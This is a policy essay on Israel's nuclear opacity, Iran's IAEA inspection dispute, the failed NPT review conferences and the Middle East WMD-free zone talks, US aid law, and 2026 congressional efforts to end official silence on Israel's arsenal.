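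Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The attack, which was meant to stop Iran from making a bomb, also prevented an inspection that might have shown how close Iran was to making one. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from November 2026, when inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

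Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and struck Revolutionary Guard headquarters, air defences and missile sites. The war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

#### Who is to blame for the missing inspections?

In the three months before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran told the agency that monitoring talks could not proceed while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports.

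The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and noted that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to a visit. Iran's ambassador replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state media outlet.

Iran has a real security problem, because an accurate report on where its uranium is could help an enemy bomb it. But safeguards are a legal obligation, and Iran is also using access as a bargaining chip. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi: We Do Not Know Where Iran’s Nuclear Material Is* (2026) cites the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, as saying that Tehran now ties the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

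Iran remained a member of the NPT in November 2026. It told the IAEA that it would fully resume safeguards once legal and practical conditions allowed. Some of its politicians want to leave the treaty, which would require three months' notice.

### Does force fill a gap in enforcement?

The NPT has no enforcement body. The IAEA can report a violation to the Security Council, but any of the five recognised nuclear powers can veto a response. In Syria's case, the agency took almost four years after the bombing of al-Kibar to reach its finding, and the Council then did nothing. If Israel had relied on that process, the reactor could have been making plutonium long before the IAEA's board voted.

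Israel had evidence of the al-Kibar reactor months before the strike but did not share it with the IAEA, so the agency had no chance to inspect the site before it was bombed. The IAEA received the American evidence only in 2008. An early demand for a special inspection might have failed, but it would have exposed the project and made it harder for North Korea to finish the reactor.

Supporters of force also have to show that it stops a programme for longer than the alternatives would. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the result depends on how advanced the programme is:

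- A state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, or find no supplier willing to help. Syria fits this description.
- A state partway to making its own bomb material may give up, or may try harder because it now wants a deterrent against the next attack. Iraq tried harder.
- A state that can already make bomb material can rebuild fastest, and its leaders may stop hesitating. Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as an example, fourteen years before the strikes.

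Three cases cannot prove this pattern, and Iraq's war with Iran gave Saddam other reasons to want a bomb. Iran has not visibly rushed towards a weapon since June 2025, and the damage to its plants has probably set back large-scale enrichment. But bombing cannot remove Iranian scientists' knowledge of how to build centrifuges, and nobody outside Iran can be sure what those scientists are doing now.

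Even a successful strike may need repeating. Before any attack on Iran, the Arms Control Association warned that governments choosing force would have to bomb again or get inspectors in to dismantle what was left. Israel and the United States returned to war with Iran within nine months. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli security institute INSS, says that waiting can sometimes bring a less drastic solution, as when Libya gave up its programme.

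### Does it make membership look worthless?

Iraq and Iran had accepted inspections at sites that Israel later bombed, while Israel accepted none at Dimona and kept American support. A government could conclude that joining the treaty exposes its nuclear sites without protecting them. The Security Council accepted part of this argument in 1981, when it described the Osirak raid as a threat to safeguards everywhere. It did not similarly condemn the June 2025 attack on Iran, in which the United States, a permanent member, took part.

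The record of withdrawals from the treaty does not support the argument so far. Neither Iraq nor Syria left after being bombed, and dozens of countries joined after 1981. But staying in can be useful to a government that means to cheat, as Jafar told Saddam, so the access members give inspectors is a better measure than whether they stay. Iraq hid its nuclear work after 1981, and Iran has kept inspectors away from its bombed sites and uranium since 2025.

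The attackers are only partly to blame for that loss. Syria hid its reactor before Israel bombed it, and Iran was already violating its safeguards obligations and had been limiting inspectors' access for several years before it was attacked. But the attacks gave Iran a stronger reason to withhold information and a more persuasive excuse for doing so.

Iranians would object to American bombing of inspected sites even if Israel had no nuclear weapons, but tolerance of Israel's arsenal makes the objection harder to answer. In 1981 the United States voted to call on Israel to accept safeguards, then did little to make that happen. It has also punished Israel less for each attack: it briefly delayed delivering jets after Osirak, stayed silent after al-Kibar, and joined the attack on Iran.

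Wider damage to the treaty would show up if other members delayed declaring new plants, or restricted inspectors, for fear that their reports would guide an attack. Only Iran's government has openly given that reason, but others acting on it would probably not say so.

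## What the dispute has cost treaty diplomacy: the Middle East zone and the NPT reviews

Arab governments have pursued their complaint about Israel's arsenal mainly through diplomacy. For half a century they have asked for a treaty that would make the Middle East a zone free of nuclear weapons. Since 1995 they have pressed for it at the NPT's review conferences, where members try to agree on a final document by consensus. The last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without a final document, but only the 2015 conference failed over the Middle East zone.

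Latin America, the South Pacific, South-East Asia, Africa and Central Asia already have nuclear-weapon-free zones. Countries in these zones promise not to make or host nuclear weapons, and they ask the recognised nuclear powers to promise not to use such weapons against them. No country had its own nuclear arsenal when it joined one of these zones, but a Middle East zone would require Israel to give up its arsenal.

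### From the 1974 proposal to the 1995 bargain

Iran proposed the zone in 1974, with Egypt as co-sponsor. The UN General Assembly approved it that December with no votes against, though Israel abstained. From 1980 the Assembly passed a similar resolution every year by consensus, which meant that Israel accepted the goal too. But Israel wanted the countries of the region to negotiate the zone directly with one another, and most Arab governments did not recognise Israel.

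In 1990 President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt widened the proposal to cover chemical and biological weapons. Iraq, Syria and Libya had chemical weapons, so the wider zone would also have removed a threat to Israel.

Israel and several Arab states talked directly in the early 1990s, in a working group on arms control that grew out of the Madrid peace conference. Egypt wanted to discuss Israel's nuclear weapons early, while Israel wanted to begin with modest steps, such as advance notice of military exercises, and leave nuclear weapons until the region was at peace. The talks broke down over this disagreement in 1995.

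The NPT's initial 25-year term ended the same year, and members had to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty permanently or for a fixed period. Egypt said it could not support a permanent extension while Israel stayed outside the treaty. The United States and its allies had enough votes for a permanent extension, but they wanted a decision without a vote because governments on the losing side might feel less bound by the result.

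The Arab states drafted a resolution that named Israel, but Washington would not accept it. The United States, Britain and Russia then sponsored a milder text. It called on all Middle Eastern countries still outside the treaty to join "without exception" and asked governments to take practical steps towards the zone. The conference adopted it along with the permanent extension. Oman, Djibouti and the United Arab Emirates were also outside the treaty then, but they had joined by 1997, which left only Israel.

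Arab governments can therefore fairly say that they gave something in return for the resolution. Their consent allowed the treaty to be extended without a vote, although the extension would probably have passed anyway. But the resolution set no deadline and did not say what would happen if nobody carried it out. Once the treaty was permanent, the Arab states could no longer threaten to withhold their support for renewing it. They could only withhold their agreement to the final documents of later review conferences.

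### Peace first or disarmament first

Israel says it supports a zone, but only as the last stage of a wider peace. It wants its neighbours, including Iran, to recognise it and end their conflicts with it before it discusses giving up weapons it regards as insurance against destruction. It also argues that NPT membership offers little reassurance in a region where Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke the treaty's rules while they were members.

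Israel set out its terms for negotiations in a paper for the 2015 review conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. It wanted direct talks without outside sponsors, an agenda covering every kind of security threat in the region, and decisions by consensus. The American position is similar. In 2012 the State Department said a zone would first require "comprehensive and durable peace" and full compliance by every country in the region with its arms control obligations.

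The Arab states consider disarmament part of making peace. They gave up the right to nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT, and they see no reason to wait until Israel decides the region is safe enough for it to do the same. In their 2019 working paper, they call on Israel to eliminate its whole stockpile, join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons and ratify the ban on nuclear tests. They also reject the common Western argument that outsiders can do little because the countries of the region must agree on a zone freely. In their view, the governments that sponsored the 1995 resolution took on a duty to press Israel.

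Saudi Arabia repeated in a 2026 speech that creating the zone was a collective international responsibility, and criticised Israel's refusal, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In the same speech it condemned Iranian attacks on civilian sites in the kingdom and told Iran to cooperate fully with the IAEA.

Peace with some of its neighbours has not brought Israel noticeably closer to a zone. It has had peace treaties with Egypt since 1979 and Jordan since 1994, and it established relations with the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco in 2020. Arab diplomats can reasonably suspect that Israel would set new conditions if it got the peace it asks for. But Iran still rejects Israel's existence and has repeatedly fired missiles at it since 2024, so that peace is a long way off.

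### The conference that never met

At the 2010 review conference, NPT members agreed that the UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution would convene a 2012 conference on the zone, to be attended by every country in the region. Israel had no vote because it was not a member. A day after the review ended, Israel called the final document "deeply flawed" and said it could not help carry it out.

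In October 2011 the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava began preparing for a conference in Helsinki. Iran announced on 6 November 2012 that it would attend. On 23 November the United States said the conference could not take place because of conditions in the Middle East and because the countries there had not agreed on terms. It added that it would not support a conference at which any country faced "pressure or isolation".

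Of the other two sponsors, Britain wanted more preparation, while Russia wanted a new date no later than April 2013 and said that some countries had not yet agreed to attend. Israel was the most important of those countries, but Washington's statement did not name it.

No conference had taken place by the end of April 2013. On 29 April Egypt walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva, saying it could not keep attending meetings whose agreements nobody carried out. It missed the rest of the session but returned the following year.

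Israel and several Arab states then met five times in Switzerland between October 2013 and June 2014. According to Israel, these were their first direct talks on the subject in more than 20 years. Israel says it accepted the invitation eight months before the Arab states did, and that the talks stopped when Arab representatives asked for new instructions. The Arab states say Israel obstructed all serious preparations. The two sides disagreed mainly about the agenda, since Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general and the Arab states wanted to concentrate on weapons of mass destruction. Israel's attendance shows it was willing to talk, but it would not set a date for the conference until everyone had agreed on the agenda and the concluding document. This condition let it postpone the conference indefinitely.

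At the 2015 review conference, the Arab states tried to end that veto. The final draft would have had the UN secretary-general convene the Middle East zone conference by 1 March 2016, even if the region had not agreed on an agenda. The United States, Britain and Canada refused to accept the draft, and the review ended without a document. Prime Minister Netanyahu thanked President Obama for the US refusal.

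To protect a country outside the treaty, the United States gave up a final document that most members were ready to accept. This is the clearest harm from tolerance in the treaty's diplomatic record. American officials reasonably objected to a fixed deadline, because a conference that Israel refused to attend could not have created a zone. But they had agreed in 2010 to a conference in 2012, and had no other plan for getting Israel to attend one.

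### Yearly conferences without Israel

The Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly in 2018, where they needed only a majority. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to hold a one-week conference in New York every year until the region had completed a binding treaty. It invited all Middle Eastern countries as members and the five recognised nuclear powers as observers.

The conference decides by consensus, so Israel could block any text by attending. It stays away partly because the mandate requires the conference to work from the 1995 resolution, which already calls on Israel to join the NPT. Attending would also make opacity harder to maintain, since Israeli diplomats would have to discuss how inspectors might verify the removal of weapons that their government has never admitted having.

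The first session, in November 2019, brought together 23 countries from the region. They issued a declaration that invited the rest to join. The second adopted rules of procedure and set up a working committee, according to the United Nations' *Participants Adopt Report, Rules of Procedure for Conference on Establishing Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone*. Since then delegates have discussed much of what a treaty would contain, and their reports show where they disagree:

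- **Joining the NPT.** In 2023 the participants agreed that a country would have to join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons before it could join the zone. Israel would therefore have to disarm before it received any of the zone's protections.
- **Taking effect.** Some want every country in the region to ratify the treaty first, which would give Israel a veto even if it never attended. Others want to settle this later.
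- **Inspections.** Some want to consider requiring the Additional Protocol. Many others insist that it remain voluntary.
- **Dismantlement.** At the 2024 session, one proposal was to work out with IAEA experts how to monitor the removal of nuclear weapons before the treaty took effect.
- **Attacks.** One proposal would ban physical attacks and cyberattacks on peaceful nuclear sites.

The delegates have made most progress on matters that do not depend on Israel. In 2025 they discussed legal promises by the nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members of the zone, and a body that could send fact-finding missions to settle disputes. Of the conference's 24 members, 22 took part that year, according to *Sixth Session of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Israel and Comoros were absent,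 as was the United States, the only recognised nuclear power that did not attend. In 2024 the participants had asked the conference's presidents to seek the secretary-general's help in getting Israel and the United States to attend.

Oman chaired the seventh session, which it had scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman chairs meeting for Conference on a Middle East Weapons of Mass* (2026) describes the preparations, and Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026) reported the session under way on 17 November. That day the UAE renewed its commitment to a treaty and said it hoped for progress that took account of the region's legitimate security concerns, according to the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad. Israel and the United States had stayed away from earlier sessions, and neither is known to have attended this one. By early December,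 little was publicly known about what the session had agreed.

### Three failed reviews and their causes

The 2018 decision probably helped the NPT by giving the Arab states somewhere else to pursue the zone. They still insist that the 1995 resolution remains in force, but disagreement over the zone did not cause either of the next two review conference failures. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies the main dispute at each conference.

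| Review conference | What prevented agreement | Main opponents | Role of the zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | A plan to convene a conference on the zone | The United States, with Britain and Canada, against the Arab states | Decisive |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine | Russia against Ukraine's supporters | Not the cause |
| 2026 | Wording about Iran, with difficulties in other sections too | The United States against Iran | Discussed, but not the main dispute |

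In 2026 the argument centred on paragraph 15 of an eight-page draft, which said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not submit the draft for adoption because he saw that members would not agree.

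Israel was therefore involved in the 2026 dispute through its attacks on Iran. Iran would have objected to the omission even if Israel had no nuclear weapons, so the failure is weak evidence against tolerating the arsenal. Russia also weakened the document. InDepthNews says in a commentary that Russia pushed to narrow a passage on the humanitarian effects of "any use of nuclear weapons" to cover only "nuclear war", but does not consider Russia the primary cause of the failure.

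#### Should reviews leave regional disputes aside?

Mark Goodman, a physicist who worked on the treaty at the US State Department, points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that each of the three failed conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue. He argues that reviews should not focus on such issues, even though members cannot ignore them.

His proposal is attractive because, under the consensus rule, one government can block a document about safeguards, disarmament and nuclear energy over a paragraph about one region. If members dealt with regional disputes elsewhere, they might at least agree on the rest. The zone dispute has not caused a review to fail since it moved to the General Assembly, which offers some support for this idea.

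But the Middle East resolution was part of the 1995 bargain, so Arab governments would see its removal from the agenda as a second broken promise. Members also meet to assess whether governments comply with the treaty, and they can hardly do that without discussing Iran. Goodman's advice would work better for the wording of final documents than for the debates. Members could record their regional disagreements in a separate summary and limit the consensus text to what they all accept.

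The failures also matter less than the language about them suggests, such as Viet's description of a third one as "disastrous for this regime". A final document is a political statement. Without one, the treaty stays in force and IAEA inspectors keep the same legal powers. Repeated failure could still make governments less willing to negotiate.

### Votes on Israel at the IAEA

Arab states have also raised Israel's arsenal at the IAEA's annual General Conference, where every member state has a vote. In September 2009 they won a vote, 49 to 45, on a resolution that expressed concern about Israel's nuclear capabilities and called on it to join the NPT. A similar resolution failed a year later, 46 to 51.

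The Arab states did not put the resolution to a vote in 2011 or 2012 because they hoped to improve the chances of the Helsinki conference. After the conference was cancelled, they put it to a vote again every year from 2013 to 2015 and lost each time, the last by 43 to 61. The United States and its allies argued that singling out Israel would make regional talks harder.

Egypt has had more success with a separate resolution that asks every country in the Middle East to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, without naming Israel. The IAEA adopted it again in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). The General Assembly also gave more support to a regional measure in 2025. Its resolution in favour of a nuclear-weapon-free zone passed by 173 votes to 3, while the one telling Israel to disarm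 received 145 votes in favour.

So most governments support the goal, but a substantial minority will not confront Israel over it. Israel can cite these votes as evidence that the campaign against it has lost ground, and critics can use them to show how far American influence reaches. The votes do not show whether Arab governments have become less willing to follow the treaty's rules.

### Has the grievance changed what governments do?

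Researchers use the term "linkage" for the idea that treaty members will do less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if they think others are not doing their share. Most of the research concerns the five recognised nuclear powers' slow progress on disarmament, so it applies to Israel only by analogy.

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf examined the claim that nuclear disarmament helps nonproliferation in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (*International Security*, 2012). He considered several mechanisms separately, including fairness, bargaining and the spread of norms, because disarmament could help through one and have no effect through another. He found reasons to expect a modest link, with other influences on governments often mattering more. Liviu Horovitz argued in *Beyond Pessimism* (*Journal of Strategic Studies*, 2015) that dissatisfaction was unlikely to make the NPT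 collapse, because its members and the great powers still had strong reasons to keep it.

The Arab record fits both arguments. No Arab government has left the treaty over Israel, even after the 2012 conference was cancelled and the 2015 review failed. Egypt's walkout in 2013 was the most dramatic protest, and it lasted only for the rest of one preparatory meeting. Leaving would have deprived Arab states of access to nuclear trade and probably some American support, without making Israel any more likely to disarm. Their continued membership therefore shows that the treaty is useful to them, whether or not they consider it fair.

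Egyptian officials have tied their refusal of the Additional Protocol to Israel's staying outside the NPT, which seems to be better evidence of linkage. But Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain, Iraq and Morocco share Egypt's complaint and, like the UAE, have brought the protocol into force, so the grievance alone is not enough to make an Arab government refuse it.

At the yearly UN conferences, delegates are designing a treaty for a Middle East in which Israel has already disarmed and accepted inspection. If Israel's arsenal were the only obstacle to the Additional Protocol, they should be willing to require the protocol in such a treaty. Yet many still want it to be voluntary, and one view in 2023 was that the zone's nuclear inspections should go no further than the IAEA's standard agreements. The reports do not identify the countries that held these views, and some countries may have been holding back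 a concession for later bargaining. Even so, sovereignty and the wish to avoid intrusive inspections seem to explain part of the resistance.

The best evidence that the grievance has changed a government's conduct is Egypt's refusal to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt announced in advance that it would not sign unless Israel joined the NPT. It refused when the convention opened for signature in January 1993 and has stayed out for more than thirty years, as one of very few countries outside the convention. Egypt may also have wanted to keep a chemical weapons option, since its forces used such weapons in Yemen in the 1960s. It urged other Arab governments to stay out too, but most of them joined.

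## Could the United States and Israel end the silence?

Egypt wants Israel to give up its weapons and join the NPT. Admitting that the weapons exist would be a much smaller step, and either the United States or Israel could take it alone. Neither has done so, partly because many people believe that American law would then require cutting off aid to Israel.

### What the Symington and Glenn Amendments penalise

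The two aid laws that Congress passed in the 1970s are now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The Symington Amendment covers uranium enrichment, and the Glenn Amendment, which Congress has since extended, covers nuclear reprocessing transfers and illegal exports for nuclear explosive devices.

| Trigger | Applies from | What stops | How a president can avoid the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symington: sending or receiving enrichment technology without full safeguards | 4 August 1977 | Economic and military aid, training grants and military credits | Certify that vital American interests are at stake and that the country has given reliable assurances that it will not acquire nuclear weapons |
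| Glenn: sending or receiving reprocessing technology | 4 August 1977 | The same aid | Certify, in each fiscal year, that a cut-off would seriously harm nonproliferation or American security |
| Glenn: smuggling bomb-related goods out of the United States | 8 August 1985 | The same aid | The same yearly certification |
| Glenn: giving a nuclear device to a state without recognised nuclear status, or such a state receiving or exploding one | Mid-1994 | Most aid, all arms sales and military export licences, government credit, American bank loans to the government and some other exports | Delay for up to 30 days of congressional session, then waive the penalty only if Congress passes a resolution allowing it |
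| Glenn: supplying such a state with secret bomb designs or components, or such a state obtaining them | Mid-1994 | The same aid, sales, credit and exports | Certify that the penalty would seriously damage vital American interests |

A country can trade in enrichment technology without penalty only if the recipient has first put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. Israel could not do that without opening Dimona to inspectors. Congress has 30 days to reject a president's certification on enrichment, reprocessing or smuggling, but it must do so by joint resolution, which the president can veto.

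The Glenn Amendment uses the NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so Israel would remain a "non-nuclear-weapon state" under this law no matter how many warheads it admitted to having.

### Would a finding about Israel cut off aid?

None of these clauses penalises a country simply for having nuclear weapons. A president could announce that Israel has had them since 1967 without triggering either amendment.

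The dates also protect Israel. France supplied Israel's reprocessing plant in the 1960s. If the uranium missing from the NUMEC factory in Pennsylvania went to Israel, most of it left about twenty years before the smuggling clause took effect. Even proof that Israel caused the 1979 flash would not trigger the current clause on explosions, which covers only explosions since 1994.

Commentators still disagree about the law. Brian McDonald, a critic of the lawmakers who raised the issue in 2026, warned that a formal finding of Israeli possession would automatically trigger both amendments and end about $3.8 billion a year in aid. "Automatically" is an overstatement, because every penalty depends on a determination by the president, and neither amendment requires him to look for violations. Mondoweiss' *There is a long history of members of Congress calling out Israel's* (2026) argues that the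 Symington Amendment does not exempt Israel's early programme, because the text contains no cut-off date. The version now in force does contain one, so the exemption is stronger than Mondoweiss suggests.

The legal risk comes from what an admission might lead investigators to find. Dimona's reprocessing plant has probably needed replacement parts since the 1970s. If Israel imported any of them after August 1977, a strict reading of the Glenn Amendment would cover them. The Symington Amendment could also apply if Mordechai Vanunu's second-hand report of uranium enrichment at Dimona was right and Israel bought some of the equipment abroad after that date.

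Acknowledging Israel's arsenal would make the Symington penalty harder to waive. To waive it, the president would have to certify that he has reliable assurances that Israel will not acquire nuclear weapons, which would be hard to do after acknowledging that it already has them. The waiver for reprocessing has no such condition.

Congress could remove these risks by changing the law. In 1999 it let the president waive almost all the penalties on India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons the year before. It has also exempted American money for protecting rhinoceroses and tigers. An exemption for Israel would probably pass more easily before an announcement than after one, when opponents of aid could use the deadline.

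Israel may also have less American aid to lose. President Trump said in early November 2026 that the United States might end nearly $4 billion in military aid at the end of the year because Israel no longer needed it, according to CNN. Without that money, the Symington Amendment would have little aid left to cut off. The Glenn penalty for a new nuclear explosion would still matter, because it also ends arms sales.

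### The American gag rule

The Energy Department bulletin that bars officials from mentioning the arsenal is apparently WNP-136, "Foreign Nuclear Capabilities", which the department has not published. The Center for Public Integrity's *The 47-year-old nuclear elephant in the room* (2014) reports that classification officers at the nuclear weapons laboratories held special briefings on how to avoid the subject. A former State Department official explained that diplomats could say "we assume" or "it's reported" that Israel had the weapons, but could never state it as fact.

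James Doyle, an analyst at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, seems to have broken the rule with one sentence in a 2013 article criticising nuclear deterrence. He wrote that nuclear weapons had not deterred Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973. Three secrecy specialists at the laboratory found nothing classified in the article. Senior officials overruled them, classified the article after publication, docked Doyle's pay and searched his home computer. The laboratory fired him in 2014 but said the article was not the reason.

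Steven Aftergood, a specialist on government secrecy, was certain that Doyle's offence was the reference to Israel, because the department cited WNP-136 and the article mentioned no other sensitive foreign programme. Doyle's superiors also disliked his argument about deterrence. If Aftergood is right, they may have used the rule on Israel to punish him for something else.

The rule also affects government records. Bryan Siebert, who guarded the Energy Department's nuclear secrets for ten years, remembered two cubic feet of documents on Israel's programme. After he retired in 2004, he asked the department for information on it, and the department refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Another former official recalled a highly classified survey of foreign nuclear weapons programmes from the 1990s that left Israel out until he complained. That omission is more worrying than public silence,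 since the survey's readers presumably needed a complete list.

The US government has disclosed the secret at least once. In the late 1970s the CIA released a 1974 assessment containing the sentence "We believe that Israel already has produced nuclear weapons." The official in charge of censoring the document said that colleagues had misread his instructions and released the parts he wanted to withhold. The government left the sentence in when it released the document again in 2008, but its employees still may not state the judgement as their own.

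A lawsuit by the researcher Grant Smith forced the Pentagon to release another document, a 1987 study of Israeli weapons technology, and The Nation treated the release as official confirmation of Israel's arsenal. But a Pentagon-funded institute had written the study, and the government did not adopt it as its position.

A president could withdraw the gag rule without a vote in Congress or Israel's consent, and a later president could restore it. But restoring it would be of limited use if serving officials had already spoken about the arsenal.

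### The challenge of 2026

On 4 May 2026, nine weeks after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, 30 House Democrats led by Joaquin Castro of Texas wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Joaquin Castro (2026), contained 11 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. Some concerned the size of the arsenal and Dimona's production. Others dealt with the war itself:

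- Had Israel told Washington what would lead it to use nuclear weapons, or given any assurance that it would not?
- What plans did the administration have in case Israel considered using them?
- How much radiation might Americans in the region face if Iran hit Dimona again?

The lawmakers also asked what rule had stopped Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, from answering Castro's question about the arsenal at a hearing in March. They asked Rubio to rescind any such restriction and offered to help change nonproliferation laws if disclosure would trigger them. The signatories included both chairs of a congressional working group on nuclear weapons, as Rostampour (2026) notes in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*.

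The State Department replied on 1 June that administrations of both parties had declined to comment publicly on "specific platforms and postures". It referred the lawmakers to the Israeli government, which does not answer such questions either. Castro called that answer "bizarre" in *Castro Demands Answers from Secretary Rubio on Israel's Nuclear Capabilities*.

Castro put the question to Rubio in person at an open hearing on 3 June. Rubio replied that "most of the world assesses" that Israel has nuclear weapons. He added that Israel had never acknowledged this and that not discussing it was "a feature of our foreign policy". Castro said he was shocked that the government would not try to learn Israel's red lines and tell Congress. Rubio called the concern fair and offered fuller answers in a classified setting, according to *Rubio: ‘Most of the World Assesses’ That Israel Has Nuclear Weapons*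 (DeCamp, 2026).

CNN called Rubio's remark perhaps the frankest public assessment an American diplomat had ever given. But Rubio attributed the judgement to "most of the world", much as earlier officials had said "it's reported". His offer of a classified briefing was a bigger departure from past practice, because in 1975 the State Department had refused to tell Congress about the arsenal even in secret.

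Castro was still waiting for a clear answer in late November. He told the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* that he would keep pressing for one and would use the majority's powers in the next Congress, according to Yakın Doğu Haber's *ABD'de bir ilk* (2026), a Turkish report on the interview. Once the Democrats take control in January 2027, they could hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending, though Trump could veto any law.

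It is unclear how many Democrats would follow Castro. In July, 103 of them voted for an amendment to end $3.3 billion in yearly aid to Israel, while 98 voted against it and 10 voted present (Jewish Insider, 2026). The amendment failed 314 to 104. Far fewer had signed Castro's letter, in which he asked only for information, although some members may never have seen it before he sent it.

The Times of Israel's *After midterm ‘tsunami,’ how to divine where the US-Israel relationship may be* (2026) notes that Benjamin Netanyahu may soon no longer be prime minister. His successor would probably want the usual private assurance that Washington will not press Israel over its arsenal, and Trump would have to decide whether to repeat it.

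### Gradual openness inside Israel

In *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010), Avner Cohen argues that opacity has become a burden on Israeli democracy. Citizens cannot hold their leaders to account for decisions they are not allowed to discuss, and parliament has little power to supervise the nuclear establishment. He wants Israel to move gradually towards openness, in coordination with Washington, and to behave as a responsible nuclear power that can explain its policy.

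Israelis have made versions of this argument since the 1960s, when the philosopher Yeshayahu Leibowitz complained that the censor was hiding the government's business from citizens. In 2013 Avraham Burg, a former speaker of parliament, said openly that Israel had nuclear weapons and called ambiguity "outdated and childish". Defenders of the policy can cite elections and polls, as they did against Vanunu, but secrecy weakens that answer in both cases.

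Israel would have to move first, but it could start without mentioning weapons. It already admits that the reactor exists, so parliament could put the nuclear agency under a detailed public law and give an independent regulator power over the safety of the reactor, which is more than sixty years old. A later parliament could repeal those measures, whereas officially admitting to nuclear weapons would be permanent in practice. Such an admission would also break the 1969 understanding unless Washington had agreed to it first.

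### A recognised status outside the treaty

In "An NPT for Non-Members" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2004), Cohen and Thomas Graham, an American diplomat who had worked on the NPT's 1995 extension, proposed a new legal status for India, Israel and Pakistan. The three countries would keep their weapons but accept duties like those of the five recognised nuclear powers, under a separate agreement linked to the NPT. They would promise not to test nuclear weapons or help other countries get them, to stop making material for weapons, and to work towards disarmament.

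Israel would probably lose little by stopping plutonium production, since it seems to have at least 350 kilograms more than it needs for its estimated number of warheads. Inspection would be harder to accept, because inspectors would have to check that Dimona had stopped producing plutonium, and Israel might still want the reactor for tritium.

Critics can object that this would reward countries for staying out of the NPT. South Africa dismantled its bombs to join, and Egypt gave up the right to build any. Both could ask why Israel should gain recognition without doing either. Supporters can answer that Israel has kept its weapons for more than half a century anyway and currently owes the treaty's members nothing. The exemption nuclear exporters gave India in 2008 shows that governments will sometimes make such a bargain, but it also added to Egypt's grievance.

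The United States and other NPT members would have to offer terms first, because Israel would gain nothing by admitting to an arsenal before it knew what status it would get. If Israel later expelled inspectors or restarted production, the other governments could cancel trade benefits, but they could not easily undo the precedent they had set.

### Disclosure to strengthen deterrence

Louis René Beres argues for selective disclosure mainly to persuade Iran that Israel's weapons could survive an attack and that Israel might use them, and less for the sake of democratic accountability. Moshe Dayan argued for a more open nuclear posture after the 1973 war, partly because he thought Israel could not afford an endless conventional arms race.

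Israel could end the silence alone and choose how much to reveal. It might begin with a general statement that it can retaliate, without disclosing how many weapons it has or where they are. It could stop there if the reaction was bad, but Iran would still remember the statement.

The benefit is doubtful, because acknowledged arsenals have not reliably prevented conventional attacks. If Israel published a red line and Iran crossed it, the Israeli government could also have to choose between carrying out its threat and losing credibility. Beres's proposal would become more persuasive if Iran built a bomb, because Israel and Iran would then need to avoid misreading each other, and silence would no longer help to keep Iran from arming.

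### The warning about neighbours

Gary Samore, President Obama's chief adviser on nuclear proliferation until 2013, told the Center for Public Integrity that an Israeli declaration would look provocative and could spur Arab states and Iran to build weapons. "So we like calculated ambiguity," he said. Matthew Kroenig gave much the same warning in 2026. CNN adds that openness could further weaken Washington's credibility when it argues against other countries getting the bomb.

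Paul Pillar, a former American intelligence officer for the Middle East, argued in a 2014 article that the silence itself leads other governments to discount whatever Washington says about nuclear weapons, because they regard the policy as "living a lie." Wary of the secrecy rules, he called Israel's warheads "kumquats" throughout the article.

Samore's warning concerns an announcement by Israel. An American statement would be less provocative, though the CIA's accidental release in the late 1970s is only weak evidence of how neighbours would react, because Washington never endorsed it and Arab governments could ignore it. The release made headlines, but no neighbour is known to have started a weapons programme because of it, and Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981. Neighbours' earlier decisions suggest that the weapons themselves, and rivalries with other countries, mattered more than official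 silence.

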